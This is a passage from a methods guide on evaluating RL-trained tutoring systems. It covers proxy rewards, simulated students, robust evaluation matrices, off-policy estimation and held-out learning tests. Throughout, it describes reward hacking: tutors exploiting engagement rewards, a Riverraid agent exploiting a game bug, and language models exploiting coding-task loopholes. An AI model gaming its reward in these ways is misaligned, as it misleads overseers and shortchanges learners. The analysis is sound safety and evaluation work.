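5. Read what the tutors did, as well as their scores.

The tutor trained directly on learning shows how much the simulated students could have learned. If it does no better than the random tutor, the training algorithm or the simulator is probably at fault, and the test provides little evidence about the proxy.

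The easiest way to vary optimisation pressure is to save the policy at several points during training. When Pan and colleagues did this for a Riverraid proxy, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. When they gave agents in a traffic simulation finer control over the cars' acceleration, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell, so a designer who logged only the proxy would have missed the decline.

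Repeated runs matter because the same training can go wrong at different times, so a single run that shows no problem may just have stopped too early. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs of language models on coding tasks and noted the step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. In one comparison, the median step from five runs differed by an average of 24% from the median of five more runs with identical settings. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always reach that point sooner.

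### Reading the actions

Tutors with similar results can teach in different ways. *RL for Adaptive Tutoring*, a Stanford course project by Alisky, Nguyen and Chen, simulated a tutor that could give the answer, give a hint, ask a probing question, set an easier subproblem or leave the student alone. The strongest policies produced nearly the same final mastery. But in the default setting, the best one intervened on 33.5% of steps, and a policy that learned only from immediate rewards intervened on 27.4%. A simple rule that favoured immediate help intervened on 63.2%. The best policy also set easier subproblems on 32.3% of steps, while the simple rule almost never did.

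A help rate doesn't show whether the students needed the help, so Alisky and colleagues also plotted how often each tutor intervened at different levels of mastery and frustration. Designers can break down most behavioural measures the same way.

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of each action | Reliance on an action that earns reward but teaches little |
| Share of each action by student knowledge | Help for students who would have managed without it |
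| Most frequent action in each session | A tutor stuck on one action, which an average over sessions can hide |
| Concepts covered and time on each | Neglect of concepts that are slow to learn or missing from the reward |
| Difficulty compared with the student's level | A drift towards easy exercises |
| Prerequisites respected | Material taught before the student can follow it |
| Gaps between reviews | Cramming, or drilling words she already knows |

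Each of these patterns can have an innocent explanation. For example, a tutor may set easy exercises because the student is struggling. Designers can check whether the tutor trained directly on learning, or a policy they already trust, shows the same pattern.

Pan and colleagues tried to automate the second comparison by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from a trusted policy's. They checked how often a harmful policy differed more than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. Using the average distance, this happened 89% of the time in one traffic task but only 45% in the COVID-19 task. Other versions of the detector did better on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one. An unusual mix of actions is therefore a reason to read some sessions but doesn't prove harm.

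### An action that raised engagement and taught nothing

*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) examines both scores and actions in SmartTutor, a simulated Python programming course. The course has 27 concepts linked by prerequisites, and the tutor has eight actions, each rated from 0 to 1 for cognitive demand. *Encourage* is rated 0. It raises engagement by up to 0.8, more than any other action, but never raises mastery.

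They compared four tutors:

- The engagement tutor's reward was engagement alone.
- The mastery tutor's reward was the gain in mastery alone.
- The mixed tutor's reward gave mastery a weight of 0.5, engagement 0.3 and the appropriateness of the action 0.2.
- The constrained tutor had the mixed reward, but it could teach only concepts whose prerequisites the student had reached, and a filter held average demand at about 0.4 or higher.

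Each tutor taught 30 sessions of 150 interactions, divided equally among struggling, average and advanced simulated students, for a total of 18,000 interactions across all tutors. The table shows the share of each action in per cent and the average gain in mastery per concept on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Action (demand) | Engagement tutor | Mixed tutor | Mastery tutor | Constrained tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
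| Encourage (0) | 25.8 | 32.6 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Simple explanation (0.2) | 16.6 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 12.2 |
| Hint (0.3) | 26.8 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| Detailed explanation (0.4) | 3.3 | 5.7 | 40.2 | 13.5 |
| Knowledge check (0.5) | 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| Example (0.5) | 20.6 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Exercise (0.8) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Challenge (1.0) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| **Mastery gain** | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

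Surprisingly, the mixed tutor encouraged students more often than the engagement tutor did, even though mastery had half the weight in its reward. The scaling of the rewards helps explain this. Before applying the weights, Olukola and Rahimi multiplied engagement changes by 3 and mastery changes by 100. One use of Encourage could therefore add 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the mixed reward. Even the mastery tutor earned only about 0.32 per interaction from mastery, which would add 0.16 at a weight of 0.5. This comparison is incomplete because teaching actions can also raise engagement, but mastery clearly had much less influence than its weight suggests. Designers who combine several rewards can check the balance by multiplying each weight by the typical size of its reward.

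The failure was partly built into the simulator, which included an action that produced the most engagement and no learning. Olukola and Rahimi call this a worst-case abstraction and note that timely encouragement may help a struggling student persist. The experiment is good evidence of what a tutor does when an action like this is available, but it provides no evidence that encouragement fits that description.

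Averages also hid some of the behaviour. In an extra test without the demand filter, the constrained tutor sometimes repeated one action for nearly the whole session. It gave a simple explanation 137 times out of 150 in one session and encouraged the student 133 times in another. The average of such sessions could look like a varied style of teaching.

A count of concepts covered would also have been useful. Under the constrained tutor, struggling students started at an average mastery of 0.05 and gained an average of 0.013 per concept, or about 0.35 in total. The second concept opens only when mastery of the first reaches 0.5. If every concept started at 0.05, the first would have reached only 0.40 even if it had received the whole gain, and these students would have spent all 150 interactions on that concept, variables and assignment.

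### The Reward Hacking Severity Index

Olukola and Rahimi summarise each tutor with a Reward Hacking Severity Index (RHSI), which multiplies the reward it earned by a measure of how often it broke three rules:

$$\text{RHSI} = \frac{V}{V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{v_P^2 + v_D^2 + v_E^2}{3}}$$

$V$ is the tutor's total reward per session and $V_{\max}$ is the highest total among the four tutors. The other terms are rates of violation:

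- $v_P$ (progress) is the share of ten-interaction windows with too little gain in mastery.
- $v_D$ (demand) is the share of windows with average demand below 0.4.
- $v_E$ (engagement) is the share of steps, after a warm-up, at which accumulated engagement exceeds 1.2 times accumulated mastery, with both rescaled.

For the constrained tutor, the square root is $\sqrt{(0.214^2 + 0.058^2 + 0.345^2)/3} = 0.237$. Its reward is 64.42/148.84 = 0.433 of the maximum, so its index is 0.102. The same calculation for all four tutors gives:

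| Tutor | $V$ | $v_P$ | $v_D$ | $v_E$ | Square root | RHSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 148.84 | 0.538 | 0.708 | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 77.95 | 0.517 | 0.580 | 0.704 | 0.605 | 0.317 |
| Mastery | 47.52 | 0.250 | 0.391 | 0.329 | 0.328 | 0.105 |
| Constrained | 64.42 | 0.214 | 0.058 | 0.345 | 0.237 | 0.102 |

The constrained tutor has the lowest index, but the index includes the demand rule, which that tutor's filter was designed to enforce. If we average only the other two rules, the constrained tutor's index rises to 0.124 and the mastery tutor's falls to 0.093, so their order reverses.

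The reward ratio is also a problem because $V$ comes from a different reward function for three of the four tutors. The mastery tutor's 47.52 is in units of mastery, and the engagement tutor's 148.84 is in units of engagement. Multiplying mastery changes by 200 instead of 100 would leave the mastery tutor's best policy unchanged, but the same teaching would then have an index of 0.210. The ratio also gives a tutor with no reward an index of 0, however badly it teaches. Without the ratio and the demand rule, the constrained and mastery tutors nearly tie, at 0.287 and 0.292.

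Olukola and Rahimi rescored the recorded sessions with 20 combinations of window length and demand threshold. The engagement tutor had the highest index in all 20, and the mixed tutor had the second highest. The order of the other two depended mainly on the threshold. The constrained tutor had the lower index in 11 of the 12 combinations with a threshold of 0.40 or less, and the mastery tutor had the lower index in all eight with a higher threshold.

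The two tutors' students also learned almost the same amount, 0.017 and 0.018 per concept. (An appendix gives differences of 0.08 to 0.14 between the two, which can't be right if no tutor's average gain exceeded 0.022.) The constrained tutor split its actions almost evenly. It encouraged students 12.2% of the time, and choosing at random among eight actions would give 12.5%. Without a random tutor for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of its result came from learning to teach and how much from being forced to vary its actions. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) later built constraints into the training itself.

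The evidence that the engagement and mixed tutors taught poorly is more convincing. Their students gained about 30% less mastery than the mastery tutor's students, and the tutors' violation scores were about twice as high, with or without the demand rule. The tutors' actions and the mastery gains are enough to show this without the index.

### A simulator without forgetting

In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) trained a tutor in a much simpler simulator, where it could only teach, quiz or review. Each concept had a mastery level from 0 to 3, and students never forgot. The tutor lost 1 point per step, gained 1 for a correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for a wrong one and gained 500 when the student reached level 3 on every concept.

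The trained tutor brought students to full mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37.33 for a fixed sequence of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. A second version, given more detailed information about the student, took about 26 steps. Both versions learned to give more quizzes, which made up 36.1% and 38.6% of their actions, compared with 33.3% for an even split. Reviews fell to 30.7% and 29.5%.

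Hallmark attributes this preference to the rewards and the lack of forgetting. The reward for a correct quiz answer offsets the penalty for taking the step. A review lowers the total reward by a full point, and it can't improve retention because students never forget what they have learned.

This explanation is plausible, but the preference is small. Over 25 steps, 36.1% is about nine quizzes, less than one more than an even split would give. The fixed sequence contained more quizzes, about twelve, because it took longer. Extra quizzes may not be bad teaching, since recalling something helps students retain it. Hallmark also didn't train a tutor with forgetting switched on for comparison, and the reward for correct answers might have produced the same preference in that tutor.

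Leaving forgetting out of the simulator still matters. Suppose a student's memory of a word has a half-life of four days, and a review on day 4 would lengthen it to eight. On day 8, she recalls the word with probability $2^{-4/8} = 0.71$ if she had the review and $2^{-8/4} = 0.25$ if she didn't. In a simulator without forgetting, the probability is 1 either way, so the review is a wasted step. A tutor trained in that simulator learns to skip the review, which improves its measured efficiency.

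### Harms the simulator leaves out

Logging more measures would not have exposed that loss, because a simulator can show only the harms it represents. Before training, designers can check which variable in the simulator would change if each harm they are worried about occurred. To show forgetting, the simulator needs students whose memories fade. To show dependence on hints, it needs to track separately what a student can do with hints and without them. If no variable would change, a good result is not evidence that the tutor avoids that harm.

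SmartTutor's simulated students, for example, do not get tired or go off task, so a tutor that would exhaust real students with difficult exercises could still look excellent in simulation.

Language models can play students in conversation, which lets designers test a tutor's explanations as well as its choice of exercises. But these simulated students may be too easy to teach. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that they gave correct answers more often than real students. According to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), they tend to drop a simulated misconception at any sign of correction and work out the answer using the underlying model's knowledge. A tutor trained with them could learn that "check that again" works as well as an explanation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that training against a simulated student can produce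 shortcuts that depend on the simulator. Changing the student model can expose some of these shortcuts.

Agents can also learn to exploit bugs in the simulation. One of Pan and colleagues' proxies for Riverraid rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high reward. Designers who find a shortcut in simulation therefore need to check whether it could work with a real student.

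Designers can add some of the missing harms to a simulation by making its students less cooperative. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) simulates several forms of disengagement and cautions that a ranking of tutors can stay the same even when individual tutors respond differently to disengaged students. Other simulated students try to talk the tutor into giving away the answer. How safe a tutor looks in that test depends heavily on which forms of persuasion the designers thought to include.

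## Repeating the evaluation with other student models and with logged data

A tutor trained in simulation learns to teach one particular student model. If designers test it on the same model, it usually looks better than it is, because training favours teaching methods whose effects the model overestimates. Suppose a student model wrongly predicts that anyone who sees a word three times in a row will remember it for good. A tutor trained on this model will show words three times in a row and get excellent results when tested on the same model.

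Random errors in the model have a similar effect. Suppose designers compare ten policies that are equally good, and the model's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the policy with the highest estimate will look about 7.7 points better than it is. Running more simulated students doesn't help, because they all share the model's errors.

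Designers can check for this by running the policy on student models that were not used to train it. They can also estimate the policy's score from records of real lessons.

### The robust evaluation matrix

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes a table with policies in the rows and student models in the columns. Designers fit each model to data from real students, run every policy on every model and enter the predicted outcome in each cell. Here is an invented matrix for the German app, with predicted scores out of 100 on a test four weeks after the course:

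| Policy | Knowledge tracing | Forgetting curve | Neural tracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook order | 60 | 52 | 55 |
| Trained on knowledge tracing | 74 | 44 | 53 |
| Trained on the forgetting curve | 63 | 61 | 54 |
| Simple rule for spaced review | 65 | 58 | 59 |

The policy trained on the knowledge-tracing model beats the textbook order by 14 points on that model but loses to it on the other two. Simulated students in the knowledge-tracing model never forget, so the policy learned not to review. The spaced-review rule beats the textbook order by 4 to 6 points on every model. That makes it the safest candidate for a trial with real students, even though a trained policy beats it in each of the first two columns.

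Designers should read the individual cells as well as the row averages. The policy trained on knowledge tracing has a higher average than the textbook order (57.0 versus 55.7) because one student model's large overestimate of the policy outweighs two unfavourable results.

### A prediction that failed in the classroom

Researchers developed the matrix in response to a disappointing experiment with a computer tutor for fractions. They had used a single student model to predict how well an adaptive policy would work, and their prediction was too high. When they tested five policies on more than 300 pupils, test scores did not differ significantly between the policies.

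They then used the matrix to choose a policy for a second experiment. The baseline policy cycled through three topics using one type of problem. In the first experiment, pupils under this policy completed about 48 problems on average, compared with 28 or fewer under each of the others, partly because its problems tended to be quick. The researchers therefore designed a policy that set the quickest problems first, based on average times in earlier data. It skipped any problem whose skills the pupil had probably already mastered, according to a knowledge-tracing model.

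The student models predicted that this policy would beat the baseline by between 0.31 and 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and most predicted at least one point. But when 220 pupils in grades four and five used the tutor, those with the new policy scored 7.97 on average and those with the baseline scored 8.12. The new policy's pupils improved slightly more between the first and last tests, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but neither difference was significant.

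The researchers identified two likely reasons. First, the pupils differed from those in the earlier data, and in a later analysis the predicted advantage was much smaller for pupils from one school district. The second, which may have mattered more, was the time each problem took. The times in every student model came from past records, in which pupils had usually reached the quick problems after many others. When the new policy set the same problems at the start, pupils took much longer over them.

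All the columns contained this error, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Designers can look for such errors by listing the assumptions that every model shares, such as how long exercises take or when students give up, and then varying the ones the new policy relies on. Here, they could have rerun the matrix with the quick problems taking 50% longer when they came first.

### Models that predict equally well but disagree about teaching

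Using the student model that best predicts students' answers may not avoid the problem, because a model can predict answers accurately under the old way of teaching and still be wrong about what would happen under a new one.

*EVOL* (2026), a paper on choosing sequences of learning material, retrained a neural knowledge tracer four times, changing only the random seed and the sample of training data. The copies predicted answers about as well as the original. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they rated the correct one as more likely to be correct 70.0% to 70.8% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the original. But their estimates of which concepts a student had mastered had a rank correlation of only 0.62, and policies developed with the original tracer all did worse on the copies.

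Different kinds of student model can disagree even more. *RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) compared five kinds, all of which predicted answers adequately in records from 5,000 learners, and used each to rank eight tutoring policies. In the subject area with the least agreement, two models ranked the same policy first only 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choices. Models that predicted answers better were only slightly more likely to agree on the ranking.

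Kadir's remedy is a rule that selects no tutor when the evidence is weak. Among other conditions, a tutor must have the highest average across the student models, stay in first place when any one model is left out, and have at least an even chance of being the best. In 1,280 simulated tests, which involved no real students, the rule used four models and the fifth served as the truth. The rule lost less than a method that always chose the winner on a single model. But when it selected a tutor, its choices were no better than those of a simpler rule that checked confidence within one model, so much of the benefit probably came from abstaining.

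### Three rewards and three student models

The choice of student model can also change the apparent effect of a reward. Two researchers at Stanford showed this in a 2026 course project on teaching personal finance. Their simulated course had 16 concepts, from budgeting to retirement planning, with 21 prerequisite links between them. At each of 50 steps, the tutor chose a concept and one of three difficulty levels.

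They used three student models:

- In ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing, practising one concept had no effect on any other.
- In a *coupled* version, a correct answer also improved the student's knowledge of concepts that built directly on the one practised.
- A neural tracer learned its behaviour from sessions with the coupled model.

For each student model, the researchers recorded 10,002 sessions taught by simple scripted policies. They then trained tutors on these sessions with one of three rewards, given only at the end of a session. The quiz reward was the student's expected accuracy on 48 test questions. The scenario reward was the student's expected success on 40 tasks that each required two or three concepts at once, calculated with the joint-success formula from the German example.

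The third reward came from a language model acting as a judge. For each student model, it compared 500 pairs of sessions and chose the session in each pair that showed better teaching. The criteria were mastery of several concepts, teaching prerequisites first and a suitable level of difficulty. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where its choice changed. They then trained a reward model on the remaining choices. This *preference reward* matched the judge's choice in 89% to 97% of comparisons held back from training.

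The researchers trained each combination of reward and student model with ten random seeds, for 90 tutors in all. They also trained tutors to imitate the recorded sessions without any reward. The table shows the average results. Breadth is the number of concepts that, if taught equally often, would give the same entropy (a measure of variety) as the tutor's actual choices.

| Student model | Training | Quiz accuracy | Scenario success | Breadth |
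|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tracing | Quiz | 0.344 | 0.106 | 1.9 |
| | Scenario | 0.346 | 0.106 | 1.9 |
| | Preference | 0.443 | 0.172 | 4.8 |
| | Imitation | 0.336 | 0.098 | 1.7 |
| Coupled | Quiz | 0.429 | 0.171 | 2.6 |
| | Scenario | 0.429 | 0.172 | 2.6 |
| | Preference | 0.521 | 0.251 | 4.0 |
| | Imitation | 0.436 | 0.175 | 2.9 |
| Neural tracer | Quiz | 0.410 | 0.152 | 3.4 |
| | Scenario | 0.410 | 0.151 | 3.5 |
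| | Preference | 0.409 | 0.160 | 1.9 |
| | Imitation | 0.421 | 0.158 | 3.1 |

The quiz and scenario rewards produced nearly the same teaching on every model. Compared with the quiz reward, the preference reward made the tutor teach more concepts on the first two models and fewer on the third, changing the entropy by +0.93, +0.45 and −0.59. These effects were large, but they partly cancelled out when the researchers pooled all three models, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). Someone who saw only the pooled result could have wrongly concluded that the reward had no clear effect on breadth.

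Other behaviour was more consistent. On all three models, the preference-trained tutors almost always taught prerequisites first, and they chose easier exercises than the other tutors.

The researchers tested each tutor only on the student model it had trained on. In a robust evaluation matrix, these would be the cells most likely to overstate how well the tutor teaches. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a tutor trained on one model would still teach well when tested on another.

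### Checking whether the optimiser failed

The narrow teaching in the breadth column was at least partly a failure of optimisation, so it does not show that a quiz reward causes narrow teaching. On the knowledge-tracing model, the tutor trained to maximise quiz accuracy reached only 0.344, while the preference-trained tutor, which taught more broadly, reached 0.443. Training on the quiz reward had failed to find a policy that good.

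Designers can run this check whenever they have trained tutors on several rewards. They score every tutor on every reward, using the same student model. If a tutor trained on another reward scores higher on the quiz reward than the quiz-trained tutor, the optimiser has failed to find a better policy. The designers should improve the training before concluding that the reward is at fault. Even if no other tutor scores higher, the optimiser may have failed, since all the tutors may be far from the best policy.

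On the knowledge-tracing model, the imitation tutors' quiz accuracy was 0.336, so training on the quiz reward had added almost nothing. On the other two models, the imitation tutors scored slightly higher than the quiz-trained tutors.

Part of the narrowness may come from how the tutors chose exercises after training. The scripted policies had picked concepts largely at random, so a tutor that imitated them would give similar probabilities to many exercises. But during testing, each tutor always chose the most probable exercise, so a slightly higher probability for one concept could lead it to repeat that concept constantly.

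The weak training also makes it hard to compare the quiz and scenario rewards. Tutors trained on either one did about as well as the imitation tutors, so neither reward had much influence on the teaching. A stronger optimiser might have produced a difference between them, since mean recall and joint success can rank students differently.

### What the judge's approval can show

The Stanford researchers also checked whether the preference-trained tutors had exploited errors in the learned reward. They showed the original judge new sessions from these tutors alongside sessions from the quiz-trained and scenario-trained tutors, and excluded verdicts that changed with the order of the sessions. In the remaining comparisons, the judge preferred the preference-trained tutors in all 78 on the first two student models. On the neural tracer, it preferred them in 14 of 15 comparisons with one alternative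 and 12 of 15 with the other.

This is good evidence that the learned reward matched the judge's preferences. If the tutors had found sessions that the reward overrated, the judge would probably have rejected many of them. But it isn't evidence that the judge's preferences are right, because the judge supplied the labels used to train the reward. If the judge wrongly favours easy exercises, the reward will overrate them, the tutors will set them, and the judge will approve.

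Quiz accuracy and scenario success offer a more independent check, because the preference-trained tutors were not trained on either. On the first two student models, the judge preferred these tutors and they also scored better on these measures. On the neural tracer, the judge still preferred them in most comparisons, although they covered the equivalent of only two concepts and showed no significant gain on either measure. The researchers suggest that tutors trained with any of the rewards taught broadly enough on this model, so the judge gave more weight to suitable difficulty. That may be right, but a judge that overlooked narrow teaching would have given the same verdicts. To find out whether the judge recognises good teaching, designers would have to compare its verdicts with how much real students learn.

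### Language models as simulated students

A simulated student built from a language model can add another column to the matrix, and unlike a knowledge tracer, it can respond to an explanation. Developers can give it a profile, a real student's past answers, or estimates of that student's ability. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that this information doesn't necessarily make the simulation more faithful. Each kind constrains a different part of the simulated student's behaviour, and only a comparison with real students shows where the simulation is still wrong. Teachers who reviewed simulated students found them unrealistically attentive, among other faults.

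*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* found that hardly any earlier work had thoroughly evaluated how closely simulated students resemble real ones. It compares each simulated reply with what the real student said at the same point in the conversation. The comparison covers whether the answer is correct, what kind of error it contains, what knowledge it implies and what the student is doing, such as asking a question. This is more informative than asking another language model whether the conversation seems human, since that model may not be able to tell.

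*StudentSim* (2026) trains a separate simulator for each real learner and tests it on unseen records from that learner. It also scores whether the simulator answers correctly after a tutor's guidance, which is what a tutor in training is rewarded for. A simulator can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. For example, it may perfectly reproduce a student's confusion of the dative and accusative in her old records, but those records can't show how she would have responded to an explanation that nobody gave her. *StudentSim* notes that finding this out would take controlled studies in which real students receive the same guidance.

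Using several language-model students helps only if they misrepresent real students in different ways. If one model plays ten student profiles, all ten may recover from a misconception at the first hint. A tutor that exploits this would score well with every profile.

### Estimating a score from old lessons

*Off-policy evaluation* can avoid student models by reusing records of real lessons. It estimates how a new policy would score from data collected under an old one, called the *logging policy*. The basic method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to the recorded lessons that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

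$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the outcome of lesson $i$, $a_t$ is the tutor's action at step $t$, and $h_t$ is everything the tutor had recorded before that step. The probability of a whole lesson also depends on the student's responses. Given the same history and action, each response has the same probability under both policies, so these probabilities cancel out of the ratio and the method needs no model of the student.

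Suppose a lesson has two steps, and at each one the tutor either gives the answer or sets an exercise. Under the logging policy, the two choices were equally likely. Under the new policy, the tutor gives the answer with probability 0.8 and sets an exercise with probability 0.2. Each answer in the log multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each exercise multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The outcomes in this table are invented averages.

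| Lesson | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Correct in session | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, answer | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 100% | 20% |
| Answer, exercise | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 80% | 40% |
| Exercise, answer | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 80% | 40% |
| Exercise, exercise | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 60% | 60% |

With equal numbers of each lesson in the log, students got 80% of their answers right during the session under the old policy. The estimate for the new policy is

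$$\frac{2.56 \times 100 + 0.64 \times 80 + 0.64 \times 80 + 0.16 \times 60}{4} = 92\%.$$

The same calculation for the later test gives 28%, down from 40% under the old policy.

Both estimates are correct. If the designers had logged only the answers during the session, they would have had sound evidence that the new policy raised their measure from 80% to 92%, and no sign that students would remember less. Importance sampling avoids the errors of a student model, but it estimates only the outcomes that the designers recorded. If the recorded outcome is a bad proxy, the designers must also log a better one, such as the score on the later test, to discover the harm.

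Like Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, the method doesn't work for a policy that takes actions the old one never took. The designers must also know how likely the old policy was to choose each action, which is easy if the tutor recorded those probabilities and harder if students chose some exercises themselves.

### Why long lessons are difficult

The weights become more extreme as lessons get longer. After two steps, the largest weight in the example is 2.56. After twenty, it is about 12,000, so a few unusual lessons can dominate the estimate.

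A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of lessons by the average squared weight to get an effective sample size. In the example, each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.36, which is one more than the chi-squared divergence between the two policies at that step. With 10,000 recorded lessons, the effective sample size is about 5,400 for two-step lessons but only about 21 for twenty-step lessons.

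Designers can reduce the problem by weighting each reward only by the choices that came before it, since later choices can't affect it. They can also use the *doubly robust* method, which predicts the new policy's score with a model, then uses importance sampling to estimate and correct the model's error. With enough data, this method gives the right answer if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are correct.

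### A test with an educational game

In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used importance sampling to choose a policy for Refraction, a puzzle game in which players learn about fractions by splitting laser beams to power spaceships. The tutor chose the order of the concepts, each taught in a set of two to four levels. It made only six decisions per game, so the importance weights stayed manageable.

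The researchers first collected data from about 11,300 players, for whom the game chose at random among the permitted concepts. They then used these data to compare many policies, splitting the records by date so that a policy had to work in a period it had not trained on. (Different children play during school holidays, for example.)

The comparison also showed a weakness in choosing student models by how well they predict. When the researchers raised the number of hidden states in one model from 10 to 20, the model predicted new records better, but the policy derived from it had a lower estimated reward.

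They then tested four policies with 2,000 new players, 500 per policy. The adaptive policy that had looked best offline earned 32% more reward than either a random order or the order chosen by the game's designers. Each policy's average reward fell within the 95% confidence interval of its offline estimate, although the intervals were fairly wide.

The reward counted the concepts a player completed after the first one. The 32% gain was 0.38 of a concept, or about one extra level. Mandel and colleagues did not measure learning, because players could quit at any time and few were likely to stay for a final test. They argued that completing a concept requires some mastery of it, but noted that players can eventually get through most levels by trial and error. The experiment shows that the offline method found a policy that kept children playing through more of the game. It does not show whether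 they knew more about fractions afterwards, and reanalyzing the same records could not settle that question.

### How reliable the estimates are in tutoring

Off-policy evaluation may choose the wrong policy even when the logged outcome is learning. *Get a Head Start* (Gao, Yang and Chi, 2024) studied a university probability tutor that decides whether a student should solve the next problem alone, solve it with the tutor or study a worked solution. The reward was the improvement from the exam before tutoring to the exam after it. The researchers had records from 1,148 students and four candidate policies, three trained and one designed by experts. The following semester, they randomly assigned 140 students to the four policies.

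Standard estimators tended to rank first a policy that beat the experts' policy but was not the best of the four. Adding artificial records made the estimates more accurate, reducing the smallest error from 9 points to 3, but most of the estimators still ranked the same policy first. Estimates can be accurate on average and still misrank similar policies.

The chosen policy helped students overall, but it also had a negative average learning gain in two groups of weaker students. Only four students in one group and three in the other received that policy, so the result is a reason to check subgroups rather than evidence of harm. The researchers' own method chose a policy for each group separately. Students in both groups had positive average gains under its choices, but these averages also came from very few students.

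In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) applied several estimators to four tutoring datasets, the largest with 100,000 students. They treat agreement between the estimators as a sign of reliability, which is useful because some rely on a student model and others don't. The old policies' probabilities of choosing each exercise weren't available, so the researchers estimated them from the exercises that students of different abilities had received. They calculated each student's ability from her whole record, including answers she gave after the decision in question, which a tutor in use wouldn't have.

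Their reward is zero for a wrong answer. For a correct one, it is the difficulty of the exercise minus the difficulty of the easiest exercise available:

$$r = y\,(a - a_{\min})$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a$ is the exercise's difficulty. The aim is to set the hardest exercise that a student can still solve. Girard and colleagues describe this as a proxy for suitable challenge, not a direct measure of learning.

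The reward depends on $a_{\min}$, so the easiest exercise in the collection affects which exercises count as suitable for every student. In the student model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Yet for a student with an estimated ability of 0, the reward is highest on one dataset when she has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and on another when she has a 47% chance, only because the first dataset contains much easier exercises. Adding a few very easy exercises that nobody uses would make the best policy assign easier work to everyone.

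All the estimators could give similar values for such a policy without revealing this flaw, because they all estimate the same reward. Designers can use a log to find out whether students learn more from the easier or the harder exercises only if it includes a separate measure of learning, so they need to plan that measure before they collect the data.

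## Measuring learning with tests the system was not optimised for

The goal statement for the German course specifies most of what a held-out measure should test: whether the student can write without help, three months after the course, about an everyday situation they haven't practised.

### Building the test

Unlike a practice session, a test of broad mastery uses new items, combines concepts, includes unfamiliar kinds of problem, comes after a delay and allows no help from the tutor. Each change can expose a different failure, so it helps to introduce them one at a time.

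In this invented example, designers randomly assign students to a textbook course or to a tutor trained to maximise correct answers. They then test how well the students use the dative case.

| Test | Failure it can expose | Trained tutor | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised sentences, with hints | | 92% | 80% |
| The same sentences, without hints | Dependence on help | 84% | 76% |
| New sentences that need the dative | Memorising particular sentences | 66% | 65% |
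| New sentences that also need word order and verb endings | Knowing each concept only in isolation | 45% | 50% |
| A message about an unfamiliar situation | Not recognising which concepts a problem needs | 38% | 45% |
| Another such message three months later | Forgetting | 22% | 36% |

The comparison with the textbook students is evidence against the tutor, but the drop from 92% to 22% isn't, because the tests get harder and scores fall in both groups. The tutor's lead shrinks from 12 points to 8 without the hints and to 1 when the sentences are new, and its students are 14 points behind on the last test. If the designers had given only that test, they would have known that the tutor taught badly but not why.

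The test items should cover the whole course, in proportion to each task's importance in the goal statement. This usually takes more items than one student has time for. Designers can write 200 items, give each student a random 20 and average the results over all students. This gives only a rough score for any one student, but a good estimate of what the group can do.

The people who write the test items should work from the curriculum rather than from the tutor's exercises. Someone else can then check that the items don't repeat the exercises, including as near-copies. If the tutor drilled *Ich gebe dem Mann den Schlüssel*, an item that only replaces the key with a book tests very little.

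Designers should also try the test on a few beginners and a few advanced students. If nearly everyone scores close to zero or close to full marks, the test can't distinguish a good tutor from a bad one.

### Learning and performance

Psychologists have long distinguished learning from performance, and the distinction explains why practice scores can't replace such a test. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines *learning* as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and transfer to new situations. *Performance* is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards. The review describes many experiments in which one improved without the other.

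In one experiment, some students studied the material repeatedly, while others spent most of that time taking tests on it. Five minutes later, the students who had kept studying recalled 50% and the others 28%. Two days later, the figures were 23% and 25%. The 22-point lead had disappeared, though the 2-point difference in favour of the tested students is too small to matter much.

A later experiment with prose passages found a clearer reversal. Students who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than students who read it once and then took a test without feedback. After a week, those who had taken the test recalled 56% and those who had reread the passage recalled 42%. A tutor rewarded for recall at the end of the session would therefore choose rereading, and its students would remember less a week later.

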